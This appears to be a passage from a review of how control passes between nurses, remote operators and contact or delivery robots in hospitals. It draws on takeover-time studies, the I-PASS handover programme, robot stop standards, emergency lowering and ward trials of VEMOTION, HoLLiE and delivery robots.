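Measurements of how long people need to take back control come mainly from driving. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take over from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. They took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had practised.

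Takeover times vary widely around the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers also need time to regain full control after they put their hands on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became stable.

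Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for a nurse and a contact robot. The nearest figures are for a robot that fetches medicines. Its developers estimated from an earlier experiment that a person beside the robot takes 10 to 50 seconds to resolve a problem and a remote operator takes 40 to 90 seconds. They made these estimates for a computer simulation, and the times include finding and correcting the fault as well as taking control.

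A nurse cleaning a wound is more like a driver holding a phone than one watching the road. Even if she took over in 2.7 seconds, the driving average, she would be far too late to catch a leg that falls in a fifth of a second. A contact robot must therefore never rely on a quick human takeover to keep a limb from falling. It has to keep carrying the leg until someone confirms that they are holding it, however long that takes.

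### Sharing a robot between a remote operator and a local nurse

The medicine-fetching robot is IONA, built at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. It has an arm on a motorised chest and a wheeled base, and it doesn't hold patients. It is the most fully described system in which remote and local staff share a nursing robot. *Multilateral Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration for Robotic Nursing Assistance* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2024) explains how control moves between the remote and local staff.

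IONA follows its own program until it runs into a problem, such as a medicine it can't find. Its software matches the problem to a list of error types and, depending on the type, sends a request for help to either the remote operator or the local nurse. The remote operator views camera images on a screen, draws a box around an object and presses a button such as "Grasp" or "Set Aside". The local nurse wears an augmented-reality headset that displays the problem and suggests what to do. Each can also ask the other for help. After finishing, the nurse clicks a check mark and the robot resumes its program. The robot's autonomy can therefore be adjusted in steps, with a person taking over one action at a time while the robot still plans its joint movements.

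In the first experiment, 20 participants acted as remote operators while IONA collected eight medicines from shelves. They also answered mathematics questions, as a stand-in for other work. An experimenter played the local nurse. The participants either worked alone, could choose to call the experimenter, or had the robot decide whom to ask. When the robot decided, it sent 75 per cent of its problems to the experimenter.

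The work went faster with a local helper, and participants who called more often saved more time. But some hardly called because they felt confident, enjoyed steering the robot, or did not want to burden the other person. Deciding whether to ask for help also took effort. Being able to choose did not make participants answer the mathematics questions faster than working alone, but they did answer faster when the robot chose for them. Pupil size, which increases with mental effort, did not differ between the three conditions, although participants rated their workload lowest when the robot chose.

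Genua and colleagues conclude that the robot should decide who helps. Their experiment supports this only from the remote operator's point of view. The local helper was an expert with no patient to look after, and a nurse with patients might have to handle three quarters of the robot's problems.

The follow-up gave both people other work. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, recruited another 20 participants in pairs, one remote and one local, who solved Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help. The robot assigned its problems either at random or to the person with the higher expected reward:

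ER = Λ × (G − C)

Λ estimates whether the person can do what the problem requires. G is higher for people who have solved earlier problems quickly, especially if the current one is urgent. C is the person's share of all repair time so far, which the robot uses to spread the work.

| Result | Random assignment | Adaptive assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Total time the robot waited for a solution | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
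| Problems solved within the time limit, team | 69% | 85% |
| Remote operators | 40.5% | 55% |
| Local operators | 99.2% | 100% |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

Adaptive assignment clearly helped the robot, but it may have given the local operator more work. The gap between the two operators' repair times shrank from 132 to 34 seconds. If the remote operator spent longer on repairs in both conditions, the local operator's repair time rose from roughly 90 to 112 seconds. This did not harm the local operator's Sudoku performance, but a person can put down a Sudoku at any moment. The formula does not account for what someone is doing at the time, so the system could call a nurse who is holding a wound closed.

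Remote operators still missed the time limit for 45 per cent of their problems. If a robot had misplaced a medicine box, this would only delay the task, but if it were holding up a patient's leg, the patient would have to wait in an uncomfortable position until somebody understood the problem. For contact robots, remote operators are therefore better suited to planned steps than to intervening when a hold is going wrong.

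IONA's screen also shows how mode confusion can arise. Genua and Li (2024), in *Designing a Human-Robot Collaborative Interface for Nursing Robots Failure Recovery*, describe a panel that the remote operator can switch on to communicate with the local nurse. While it is on, "Grasp" and "Place" create visual instructions for the nurse instead of commanding the robot. An operator who forgets that the panel is on will wait for a robot that never moves. It is worse if she thinks the panel is on when it is off, because the robot will reach for an object that the nurse may also be reaching for. The paper presents the design without testing it, so nobody knows how often operators would make these mistakes. Separate buttons, labelled "Robot: grasp" and "Ask nurse to grasp", would remove the ambiguity.

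When a bedside nurse passes command of a contact robot to a remote operator, she has to describe what the cameras miss, such as a painful hip or scissors under the blanket. The operator repeats this and says what she intends to do first. The nurse remains in command until the operator accepts, so an unanswered request never leaves the robot without an operator. After the handover, guiding the arm by hand should pause the remote commands, or the nurse and the operator could move it in different directions at the same time.

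### Letting a trainee take over one step

Grubert and colleagues suggest that an experienced worker could hand one step to a trainee while keeping the right to approve or interrupt it. This is harder to do well than a complete handover, because each person may think the other is watching. For example, if the trainee is looking at the screen and the nurse at the wound, neither may see the patient's heel slipping out of the cradle.

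The nurse should therefore say who watches what as well as who commands, for example, "You lower the leg by five centimetres. I'm watching the wound, you watch his face and the heel." The trainee repeats this back. He also needs to see the current plan himself, because he may have been fetching dressings when the nurse approved it.

Pilots have a similar problem when an instructor and a student share an aircraft with two sets of controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration teaches them a three-part exchange. One says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first confirms. This keeps them from both holding the controls at once or both letting go. A trainee working with a robot should use the same exchange with the nurse at the start and end of the step. Otherwise, the nurse may think she has command back while the robot still accepts the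 trainee's commands.

### What can shift handover teach?

If the shift changes during the dressing, the incoming nurse has to learn about both the patient and the machine at the same time. The best-studied method for handing over the patient is I-PASS, which was developed for hospital doctors. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points in her own words.

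*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions from before and after nine children's hospitals introduced the I-PASS handover program for trainee doctors. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just part of a general rise in safety at the hospitals. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

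The study had no comparison group of hospitals that continued as before, and errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals studied. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the fall in errors can't all be credited to the order of the five items.

Later results differ. In a 2023 study of 32 hospitals, Starmer and colleagues reported a 47 per cent fall in harm related to handovers, but the figures relied on trainee doctors' own reports. A 2021 trial by Jorro-Barón and colleagues in Argentine children's intensive-care units had a stronger design, with units introducing the programme at different times. Staff gave more complete handovers, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without the programme. In 2017, Starmer and colleagues tested a version for nurses in one children's intensive-care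 unit. Handovers became more complete without taking longer, but the study did not measure harm.

The evidence therefore supports structured handovers as an easy way to pass on more of the necessary information, but gives weaker support for their preventing harm. Two parts carry over well to a bedside robot. Plans for what might go wrong can include the machine, as in "if his hip hurts, take the leg by hand before you lower the arm". And when the receiver repeats the plan, the early nurse has a chance to notice anything she left out.

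Other parts of I-PASS don't carry over. Staff use it to pass on information, which can wait two minutes, but a badly supported leg needs attention sooner. The late nurse also can't tell from a good summary whether the cradle is holding, so she has to look at the contact points and test the controls. A doctor who forgets an item can telephone her colleague later, but if someone forgets to mention a limit, the robot may act within seconds.

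The simplest solution is to avoid a shift handover while the robot is holding someone. Before she leaves, the early nurse could finish the dressing or take the leg out of the cradle. If neither is possible, her authority over the robot should continue until the late nurse has accepted it. If it expired at two o'clock, the robot would be holding a patient with no authorised operator.

### A short handover procedure

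The following procedure combines these findings for any planned change of operator. No study has tested it as a whole at a hospital bed.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold the arm still, provided that its position is safe. | The leg moves while it is unclear who commands the arm. | Inference |
| 2. The outgoing operator states the task, control mode, limits and next movement, and what might go wrong. | The new operator inherits a plan she never saw. | Tested between clinicians, with mixed results for harm; inference for robots |
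| 3. The incoming operator checks the patient and the contact points, then repeats the plan. | She misunderstands the plan, or the plan no longer fits the patient. | Repeating the plan was tested only as part of I-PASS; the physical check is inference |
| 4. One says "you have control", the other "I have control", and the first confirms. The display changes to the new name. | Nobody is in control, or two people are. | Established practice in flying; inference at the bedside |
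| 5. If weight also has to change hands, both hold the load, the receiver's hold is tested, and only then does the giver let go. | The leg falls between them. | Shared holding tried with a manikin in Oldenburg; the force limits and confirmation are inference |
| 6. The new operator approves the next movement before the arm starts. | The robot continues in a mode or with a plan that she doesn't expect. | IONA's check mark was used in medicine fetching, but not tested separately; inference for contact robots |

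If the incoming operator doesn't complete the fourth step, command stays with the outgoing operator. In the fifth step, the person giving or receiving the leg needs both hands, so someone else should operate the screen, or the robot should accept commands from a foot pedal.

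## When is stopping the robot unsafe?

The handover procedure starts by holding the arm still if its position is safe. Nearly every position is safe for a delivery robot. If a Moxi loses track of its surroundings in a corridor, it can stop and wait for help, and at worst it blocks a door or delays a sample. Stopping a contact robot can be unsafe because it is still holding somebody, and in the hypothetical dressing change, the nurse may have scissors in the wound when it stops.

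In engineering, a machine's safe state is the condition it should enter after a fault so that nobody is harmed. For a contact robot, the safe state depends on which part of the body it is holding and what lies underneath.

### Four ways to respond to a fault

| Response | When it suits | Injuries it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: brakes lock every joint | The position is comfortable and help is near | Crushing, if the arm has trapped something; strain, if the patient moves against a rigid arm; skin damage, if the wait is long |
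| Hold with yielding joints: motors carry the load but give when pushed | Power, motors and sensors still work | A sagging limb, or too much force if a sensor reads wrongly |
| Lower slowly | The space underneath is clear | A trapped hand or drip line; pain in a stiff hip; a clean wound on a dirty sheet |
| Release: the arm lets go or goes limp | A person already has the weight, or the arm is crushing the patient | A fall, a fracture or a torn wound |

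For the man with the calf wound, a yielding hold is the best first response, because it keeps his leg off the instruments and gives way if he coughs. It is also the most technically demanding response. If the force sensor has failed, the arm can no longer measure how hard it is pushing, and freezing is better. The arm should lower the leg only after the nurse has checked the space underneath.

The order changes when the robot is holding a patient on his side. If the robot's arm goes limp, he may roll onto the nurse's hands or towards the edge of the bed. Lowering him means controlling that roll, which is harder than letting a leg sink onto a mattress.

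### What a stop does to motors and brakes

The machine standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. The brake descriptions below come from Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3*, which covers a later model of the arm used in the Oldenburg experiment.

- **Category 0:** The robot cuts power to the motors at once and applies the brakes.
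- **Category 1:** The motors bring the arm to a controlled standstill. The brakes then engage and the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** The motors bring the arm to a standstill and stay powered, while the safety system checks that the arm does not move.

In a category 0 stop, the crudest kind, the arm can leave its planned path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The standard's definition, however, requires only that the power goes off, and a motor without brakes coasts. A patient's leg can act as a weight on the motor, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that extra brakes may be necessary where there is an outside force of this kind.

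A category 2 stop comes closest to a yielding hold because the motors can keep carrying the load. However, ABB's *Product manual* (2022), for a robot designed to work near people, lists movement during a monitored standstill among the conditions that trigger a further stop. A patient's cough could therefore make the hold rigid, unless the designers allow for some movement.

Pressing the emergency stop button on the Franka arm triggers a category 1 stop, which leaves the patient's leg on a rigid support. Holding the leg still may be right for the first few seconds, but the stop gives the nurse no way to lower it.

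Standards for medical devices require more than stopping the robot. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires that a single fault, such as a broken wire, create no unacceptable risk. It also requires a way to free the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots that are not medical devices, describes a safe state as one without an impending hazard. Manufacturers have to work out in their own risk analysis whether a particular leg should stay up or come down, because neither standard can specify this for each case.

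Franka Robotics has not established what happens to a patient when its arm stops. It sells the arm for research and development only, and its list of misuses includes use as a medical product, care of the elderly and leaning against the arm. A company that wanted to build a bedside robot around such an arm would have to establish the effect on patients itself.

### How patient hoists get people down

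Hoists, which lift patients in a sling, have their own standard, ISO 10535 (ISO, 2021), and their makers already address this problem by treating stopping and lowering as separate functions. The Viking XL, which lifts up to 300 kilograms, has an emergency stop as well as electrical and mechanical emergency lowering controls (Direct Healthcare Group, *Full User Manual Viking XL*).

The mechanical version needs no electricity because the patient's weight drives the descent. On the hoist in Joerns Healthcare's *Hoyer Calibre*, a carer twists and releases a red knob, and the boom sinks slowly. The knob works only when the hoist is carrying a load. An engineer has to check the hoist before anyone uses it again.

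Emergency lowering has its own dangers. Invacare's *Isa Compact* warns that repeated mechanical lowering in quick succession greatly increases the speed of descent, and tells carers always to lower the patient onto a supporting surface. Another safety feature can also disable emergency lowering. The ceiling hoist in Arjo's *Maxi Sky 440 Quick Reference Guide* (2021) has an automatic brake that catches the patient if the motor or transmission fails. Once the brake has engaged, the emergency lowering no longer works, and the patient stays suspended until staff get them down with a different device.

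A robot arm is harder to lower by hand than a hoist. A hoist's boom essentially only moves up and down, whereas the Franka arm has seven joints. Several of them have to move together to keep a leg level on the way down, and unlocking a single joint makes part of the arm swing or drop. One solution would be to mount the arm on a column that can sink slowly without power, so the whole arm comes down with its joints locked.

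### If the power fails while the robot holds a leg

Someone could unplug the robot during the dressing change. If it has no battery and behaves like the Franka arm, bolts lock all seven joints, but the arm sinks a few centimetres before they catch. Franka Emika (2018) also lists a fail-safe locking system for the Panda, the Oldenburg model.

If the cradle is 80 centimetres from the man's hip and sinks by 3 centimetres, the hip moves by only about 2 degrees. He may hardly notice the movement, but the nurse will notice it if the tip of her scissors is in the wound.

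She puts down the scissors, slides her hands under the leg and lifts it out. This works only if the cradle is open at the top. A strap would need a buckle that she can undo with one hand while the leg's weight pulls on it. A powered gripper would be a poor choice, since Franka Robotics warns that it can drop objects when the power supply fails.

It is much harder to free a patient whom the arm has trapped. The Franka arm comes with a tool that unlocks one joint at a time, but the part of the arm beyond that joint can then fall, so somebody has to support it first. For another robot, ABB's *Emergency release of the manipulator's arm* similarly tells staff to make sure, before releasing the brakes, that the arm's weight will not press harder on the trapped person. A nurse who is also holding the patient's leg cannot do this alone. If someone's life is in danger, Franka Robotics instructs staff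 to press the emergency stop and push the arm away by force, even though this damages the joints.

A battery that lasts a few minutes would prevent most of these problems, because the robot could keep holding the leg and then lower it when the nurse was ready. The battery would not help if the fault were in the wiring between it and the motors, so the robot also needs a manual release.

### If the remote operator's connection drops

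Suppose a remote operator is lowering the leg with a joystick at 4 centimetres a second when the network fails. The robot can detect the failure only when the regular messages from her console stop. If it waits half a second before reacting, the leg sinks another 2 centimetres. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but would also stop the arm at every brief disturbance on the hospital's wireless network.

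Once it has stopped, the robot should hold the leg using its own controller and alert the nurse that the operator has gone. The Oldenburg arm could have held the leg, but the nurse would have had no ordinary way to send the arm back because the release button was on the remote screen. A robot with a remote operator therefore needs a full set of release controls at the bed.

Reconnecting creates another risk. The operator may have pressed "lower" several times while nothing seemed to happen. If the network delivers those commands 20 seconds later, the robot lowers the leg while the nurse has her hands beneath it. The robot should discard every command sent while the connection was down, and the operator should regain control only through a new handover.

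### If the patient's heart stops

In the invented example, the robot stands beside the pillow and its arm reaches over the man's chest to his leg. If his heart stops, the arm will be in the way of the people trying to save him. An emergency stop would be unsafe because it would lock the arm in that position.

The American Heart Association's guideline on adult basic life support, *Part 7* (2025), gives health professionals at most 10 seconds to check for a pulse. If they do not definitely feel one, they should start chest compressions. Other pauses, such as those around an electric shock, should be "as short as possible", but the guideline sets no limit in seconds. For children and infants, a limit of under 10 seconds applies to pauses in compressions generally (Guideline Central, 2025).

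The robot might need 8 seconds to lower the leg and another 6 to swing clear, or 14 seconds in all. If a nurse starts the retraction and spends the full 10 seconds feeling for a pulse while the robot retracts, compressions would begin 4 seconds late. If she recognises the arrest at once, they would begin 14 seconds late, a loss of 23 to 28 compressions at the recommended rate of 100 to 120 a minute.

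The robot could save most of this time by not lowering the leg slowly. A colleague can lift the leg out while the arm swings away. If no colleague is there, the right response is to release the leg and let it drop 20 centimetres onto the mattress, although this is normally the most dangerous of the four responses. The drop may reopen the wound, but that would do him much less harm than a delay in restarting his circulation.

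The 14 seconds may be optimistic, since the beginners in Oldenburg took 48 seconds on average to park their robot arm, though they were in no hurry. A patient there would also have been lying on his side, and the American Heart Association prefers compressions with the patient on his back on a firm surface, if this causes no delay.

Surgical teams have practised a harder version of this emergency. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) describes six teams in Dresden that each went through three simulated cardiac arrests on a manikin connected to a surgical robot. The average time from the arrest to the first compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in the third, held unannounced three to five months later. Practice and a five-step flowchart probably both helped, but the study cannot separate their effects.

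The teams needed 21 seconds on average to detach one make of robot and 41 to detach the other. But compressions began about equally soon with both, because in five of the nine simulations with the slower robot, the teams started after taking the instruments out of the body but before detaching every arm. Hübler and colleagues hesitate to recommend starting this early in surgery, where it is hard to verify that no instrument remains inside. A bedside arm has nothing inside the patient, so staff should start compressions as soon as the chest is free, even if the cradle is still under the leg.

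*Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports 37 statements that a panel of surgeons, assistants and other theatre staff agreed on about removing a surgical robot in an emergency. The surgeon should declare the removal aloud and say which arms it concerns, and the team should repeat this back. All 40 members who voted on the point agreed that an arm controlling a bleed must stay in place until something else is controlling the bleeding. These are expert opinions and nobody has tested the resulting procedure, but the last rule also applies to any robot doing something vital for the patient, such as pressing on a wound.

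A bedside robot needs separate controls for stopping the arm and moving the robot away from the bed. Staff cannot wait for it to plan a new path during a cardiac arrest, so the nurse should approve the escape path during setup. The robot also needs wheels that staff can release by hand. *Standardising robotic system setup*, an expert consensus on surgical robots, stresses the importance of the equivalent manual lever on those machines because an emergency and a power failure can happen together.

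### Who checks the patient and who restarts the robot?

In a factory, restarting a robot after a safety stop can be as simple as restoring power to its motors, according to ABB's *What is a safety stop?* At a bedside, the nurse first asks the man about pain and checks his skin, the wound and the drip line. If she has any doubt about the hold, she takes the leg out of the cradle before anyone touches the robot's controls.

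That precaution also protects him from the restart. Each joint of the Franka arm moves slightly when its lock opens, and a patient would feel that movement through the cradle.

Somebody then has to find out why the robot stopped. If the daughter pressed the button because her father winced, the nurse can deal with the cause herself. If a sensor failed, the robot should leave the room until a technician has examined it, just as the Hoyer hoist goes to an engineer after a mechanical lowering. Franka Robotics similarly lets an ordinary operator clear most safety stops, but only a specially authorised one can clear an error in a joint's position. The technician confirms that the robot works, but the bedside nurse still decides whether it may move this patient again, as set out in the table of rights.

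She also has to approve a new plan, since her earlier approval lapsed when the situation changed. If the arm sank 3 centimetres when the power failed, for example, software that resumes where it left off may start by lifting the leg 3 centimetres, a movement nobody asked for. The robot should also save its record of what happened before anyone clears the fault.

### Have hospital robots hurt anyone?

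Documented injuries from hospital robots outside surgery are hard to find. Regulators' public records and news reports don't seem to contain a confirmed case of a bedside robot injuring a patient by stopping, or a well-described near miss. However, *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) cites research on injuries and deaths when surgical robots lost power during an operation or moved unintentionally.

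The lack of reports is poor evidence that contact robots are safe. Hardly any of these robots work on wards, so they have had few chances to hurt a patient. A near miss in a laboratory may never reach a public database, and a hospital could report an accident with a robotic bed or lifting device under "bed" or "hoist", where a search for robots would miss it.

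## Can a nurse supervise a robot while caring for a patient?

Somebody has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can stop the robot's arm, free a trapped patient or approve a new plan. At the bedside, that person is usually a nurse who is busy with the patient.

To supervise a robot, the nurse has to notice a change, understand what it means, decide what to do and act, all before the patient comes to harm. An invented example shows how little time she may have. During the dressing change, the man's heel starts to slide out of the robot's cradle at 1 centimetre a second, and after 5 centimetres the leg will fall. The nurse glances up from the wound every 20 seconds. Once she sees the slip, she needs 3 seconds to understand it, decide what to do and get her hands under the leg. She will be in time only if she looks up within the first 2 seconds, a chance of 1 in 10. If the heel slides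 at 1 millimetre a second, she has 50 seconds and will always be in time.

A busy nurse can therefore supervise a robot whose faults develop slowly. The robot has to detect fast-developing faults itself, even if the nurse has been told to watch carefully.

### Why people miss what a machine does

Alarm response times give a good idea of how quickly nurses respond to machines while doing other work. In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) filmed the care of 100 patients in a children's hospital and timed nurses' responses to monitor alarms. The typical response took 10.4 minutes. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes and those with more took 10.6, which suggests how much divided attention slows responses.

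Response times also rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14.1 minutes in the eighth. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. The nurses may have had a better reason to slow down, because only 50 of the 11,745 alarms called for any action. Nurses would learn to ignore a bedside robot too if it kept alerting them to minor matters.

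Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, affects even people who are looking straight at the machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, as the most experienced group still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

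Training may not protect people from being misled by AI advice either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for those who received error-free advice.

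These doctors were judging images and written cases. A nurse can see and feel a patient's leg, which may make a robot's mistake easier to catch. But the doctors were paying attention to the machine's advice, whereas a nurse cleaning a wound may not be checking the robot at all. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test at a bedside, with a robot that occasionally holds a limb badly while a nurse works.

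### VEMOTION, a robot that moves patients' legs

The best evidence from real wards concerns VEMOTION, a contact robot made by the Munich company Reactive Robotics for intensive-care patients, who lose muscle when they lie still. *Assistive Medical Robotics for Very Early Mobilization of Critical Care Patients*, a CORDIS report on an EU-funded project, argues for the robot on the grounds that only 25 per cent of intensive-care patients receive early mobilisation, because resources are short and doing it by hand is hazardous. VEMOTION attaches to the foot of a special bed. Nurses strap the patient to the bed and fasten his feet and thighs to the robot, which then moves his legs as if he were walking. The bed can tilt by up to 70 degrees at the same time.

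Warmbein, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-assisted early mobilization for intensive care unit patients*, report its first use in two intensive-care units at Munich's university hospital, from September 2021 to March 2022. Sixteen patients had 90 sessions. The plan was two sessions a day for a week, or at least ten in all, but patients received 5.6 on average. On 161 other occasions no session took place:

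- 69 times for medical reasons
- 42 times for organisational reasons, such as a shortage of staff
- 30 times because the patient preferred something else
- 20 times because of other treatment.

The pandemic was at its height, so a quieter period might have gone better.

On average, the robot moved the patient's legs for 21 minutes. Preparation took 18 minutes and clearing up 8, and preparation did not get faster during the study. Each session took an average of 1.9 people, but that figure does not include all the work. Nurses on these units usually looked after two patients, rarely in the same room, so while one nurse stayed with the robot, a colleague had to check on that nurse's other patient. Warmbein and colleagues conclude that the robot "does not save staff resources or time".

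No serious harm occurred. Two patients had pain, and one of them stopped the session because of it. The researchers also recorded 12 errors, about one in every seven or eight sessions. Ten were mistakes in handling the robot, one was a failure to monitor the workplace and one involved a software update. Staff sometimes connected the robot to the bed incorrectly or trapped infusion lines in its straps. None of the errors hurt anyone, but members of the research team were there to help at every session, which an ordinary ward could not expect.

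Warmbein and colleagues report an adverse event rate of 1.8 per cent and compare it with 2.6 per cent for conventional mobilisation in earlier research. But two painful sessions out of 90 is 2.2 per cent, and with so few events the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 8 per cent. The comparison therefore cannot show that the robot is as safe as mobilisation by hand.

The nurses who made the handling errors had either trained on the robot for an hour and a half or learned from colleagues who had. MIRMI's *VEMO robot*, a page from the Munich robotics institute that worked on new software for the machine, claims that even untrained staff can operate it intuitively. That may be true of the leg movement, which the new software adapts automatically, but many of the mistakes in Munich happened while staff were connecting the robot and the patient.

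### What the nurses did differently

In *Can Mobilising Specialists be Relieved by a Robotic System*, Mehler-Klamt, Köstler and colleagues (2025) also observed the nurses in Munich. They watched 35 manual sessions, 55 with VEMOTION, and later nine more with nurses who used the robot routinely. The figures below come from the study's preprint (Mehler-Klamt, Koestler and colleagues, 2023).

| | By hand | With the robot | With the robot, routine users |
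|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions observed | 35 | 55 | 9 |
| Total duration | 16 minutes | 47 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Preparation | 3 minutes | 17 minutes | Almost the same |
| Sessions run by one nurse alone | 34% | 13% | 78% |
| Nurse's stress, from 0 to 10 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Patients on painkilling and sedating drugs | 11% | 60% | 78% |

Multiplying the duration by the number of nurses gives a rough estimate of staff time, which was about 28 minutes by hand, 93 with the robot and at least 56 when routine users operated it. Practice did not shorten the sessions, but it allowed one nurse to run them instead of two. This is the most encouraging result for the robot, although it comes from only nine sessions.

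The comparison is uneven because patients in the robot group were much more often sedated and ventilated, which makes patients harder to move by hand. They also got about 20 minutes of movement, while a 16-minute session by hand leaves at most 13 minutes for movement after preparation. The robot may therefore take more staff time because it is used to give sicker people more treatment.

The robot gave nurses modest physical relief. They raised their shoulders in 33 per cent of robot sessions and 69 per cent of sessions by hand, so the robot probably reduced shoulder strain. They bent their lower backs about equally often either way. Nurses who considered the robot more practicable also reported less stress, but the study can't show whether confidence in the robot reduced the stress or an easy session produced both.

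### Do the patients benefit?

Extra staff time could be worthwhile if patients recovered better, but the results so far conflict. *Effects of robotic-assisted early mobilization versus conventional mobilization* (2024) compared 16 lung-transplant patients who used the robot with 13 earlier patients who had not. The two groups did not differ significantly in time on a ventilator, length of stay in intensive care, muscle measurements or quality of life after three months.

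Joerger, Peper and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and efficacy of add-on robotic therapy for early mobilization*, report a better result from a neurosurgical department in Munich. They analysed 18 patients who were awake and could follow commands. On a test of physical and respiratory function, the typical patient gained 15 points with the robot and 4 without it, and neither group had an adverse event related to the therapy. But the robot group had 15 minutes of robot therapy on top of its daily 15 minutes of physiotherapy, so the extra exercise may explain the gain. The trial was also only partly randomised, since the first ten patients all went into the robot group and later ones alternated between the groups.

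Lorenz and colleagues have published two randomised pilot trials with ventilated patients. PracticeUpdate's *Robotic-Assisted In-Bed Mobilization for Patients With COVID-19 Ventilated in the ICU* lists the first, from 2024. The second, published in 2025, enrolled 21 people, according to the trial register entry in Veeva's *robotic assisted early mobilization in ventilated icu patients*. Trials this small can show whether sessions are feasible but can't detect rare injuries.

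### HoLLiE, a robot with several jobs

Robots that mostly don't touch patients also need people nearby. HoLLiE is a two-armed robot on a wheeled base that German researchers adapted for nursing between 2020 and 2023, with advice from staff at hospitals in Karlsruhe and Püttlingen. *HoLLiECares* (Schneider, Brünett et al., 2024) describes tests of six tasks, most of which took place in the two hospitals.

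Guiding exercises worked best of the tasks tested with patients, although HoLLiE's speech recognition was too inflexible and struggled with strong dialects. Nurses said that patients should ideally exercise for two minutes every half hour to prevent blood clots, but often forget. HoLLiE showed the movements on a screen, watched the patient with a camera and pointed out mistakes. In the first round, 18 patients exercised while a person secretly controlled the robot's responses. In the second, HoLLiE guided two patients by itself. Patients mostly copied the picture and ignored the spoken corrections, so the developers dimmed the picture after repeated mistakes to make them listen. A physiotherapist stayed in the room throughout, so the tests do not show that a nurse could leave.

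When a weak patient practises walking, one nurse leads the patient and another follows with a wheelchair. The robot HoLLiE was meant to replace the second nurse by pushing the wheelchair. It planned its route well in simulation, but when it pushed a lightweight mannequin along a real corridor, small bumps and tight curves overloaded its arms and broke its grippers. It could not push a person at all.

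HoLLiE was also meant to walk patients to examinations while they leaned on its arm, but hardware problems prevented a full test. Its arms could bear about 20 kilograms, far too little to hold up an adult who faints. Schneider and colleagues add that a patient might walk away halfway, and that some nurses value these walks because patients confide in them.

In a fourth task, nurses dictated wound records to the robot. Twenty-two nurses tried this on artificial wounds, and 15 of them estimated how much time it would save. Six expected to save 10 minutes per wound, one expected to save more, seven expected an unspecified saving and one expected none. These are guesses after a short trial, and nobody timed the work. Schneider and colleagues concede that a tablet would be enough for this task.

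### Three delivery robots and their attendants

A much longer trial took place at ChristianaCare's hospital in Newark, Delaware, which has more than 1,000 beds. ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse-led Innovation* (2025) reports that three delivery robots, meant to save nurses' time, made more than 48,600 deliveries for more than 80 inpatient units and other departments between April 2022 and August 2025.

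The robots needed human attendants, who steered them by remote control through lifts and manual doors and around obstacles. The trial began with two full-time attendants for two robots. In 2023 two attendants covered three robots, and from 2024 one attendant covered all three between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. By then the robots could use the lifts by themselves, but only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. Deliveries with an attendant's help were about five minutes faster and had fewer extreme delays.

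Pick-up and drop-off took 38 minutes on average, which is acceptable for medical records at night but too slow for much of what nurses need. The hospital linked the robots to its electronic records, so that a doctor's order for a pain-relief pump automatically sent a robot to deliver one. The link worked, but nurses considered the wait risky and preferred to fetch the pumps themselves. On another unit, nurses could press a button at 12 beds to summon a robot loaded with supplies, but they seldom did.

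The robots also made some quick errands slower. Nurses often walk to a neighbouring unit to borrow a bag of fluid. To use a robot for this, a nurse had to phone a colleague, who stopped work, called the robot, waited for it and loaded it. ChristianaCare estimates that a three-minute errand could take fifteen minutes. Insulin from the pharmacy went to a central point instead of to the nurse who needed it, so nurses had to look for it or phone about it. Staff were often unsure who should unload the robot.

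Pharmacy staff benefited most, because they could keep preparing medicines instead of delivering them. Nurses received far more deliveries than they requested, and their daily work changed little. When the grant ended, the hospital kept two robots, mainly for discharge medicines and equipment. It no longer treats nurses as the robots' main users.

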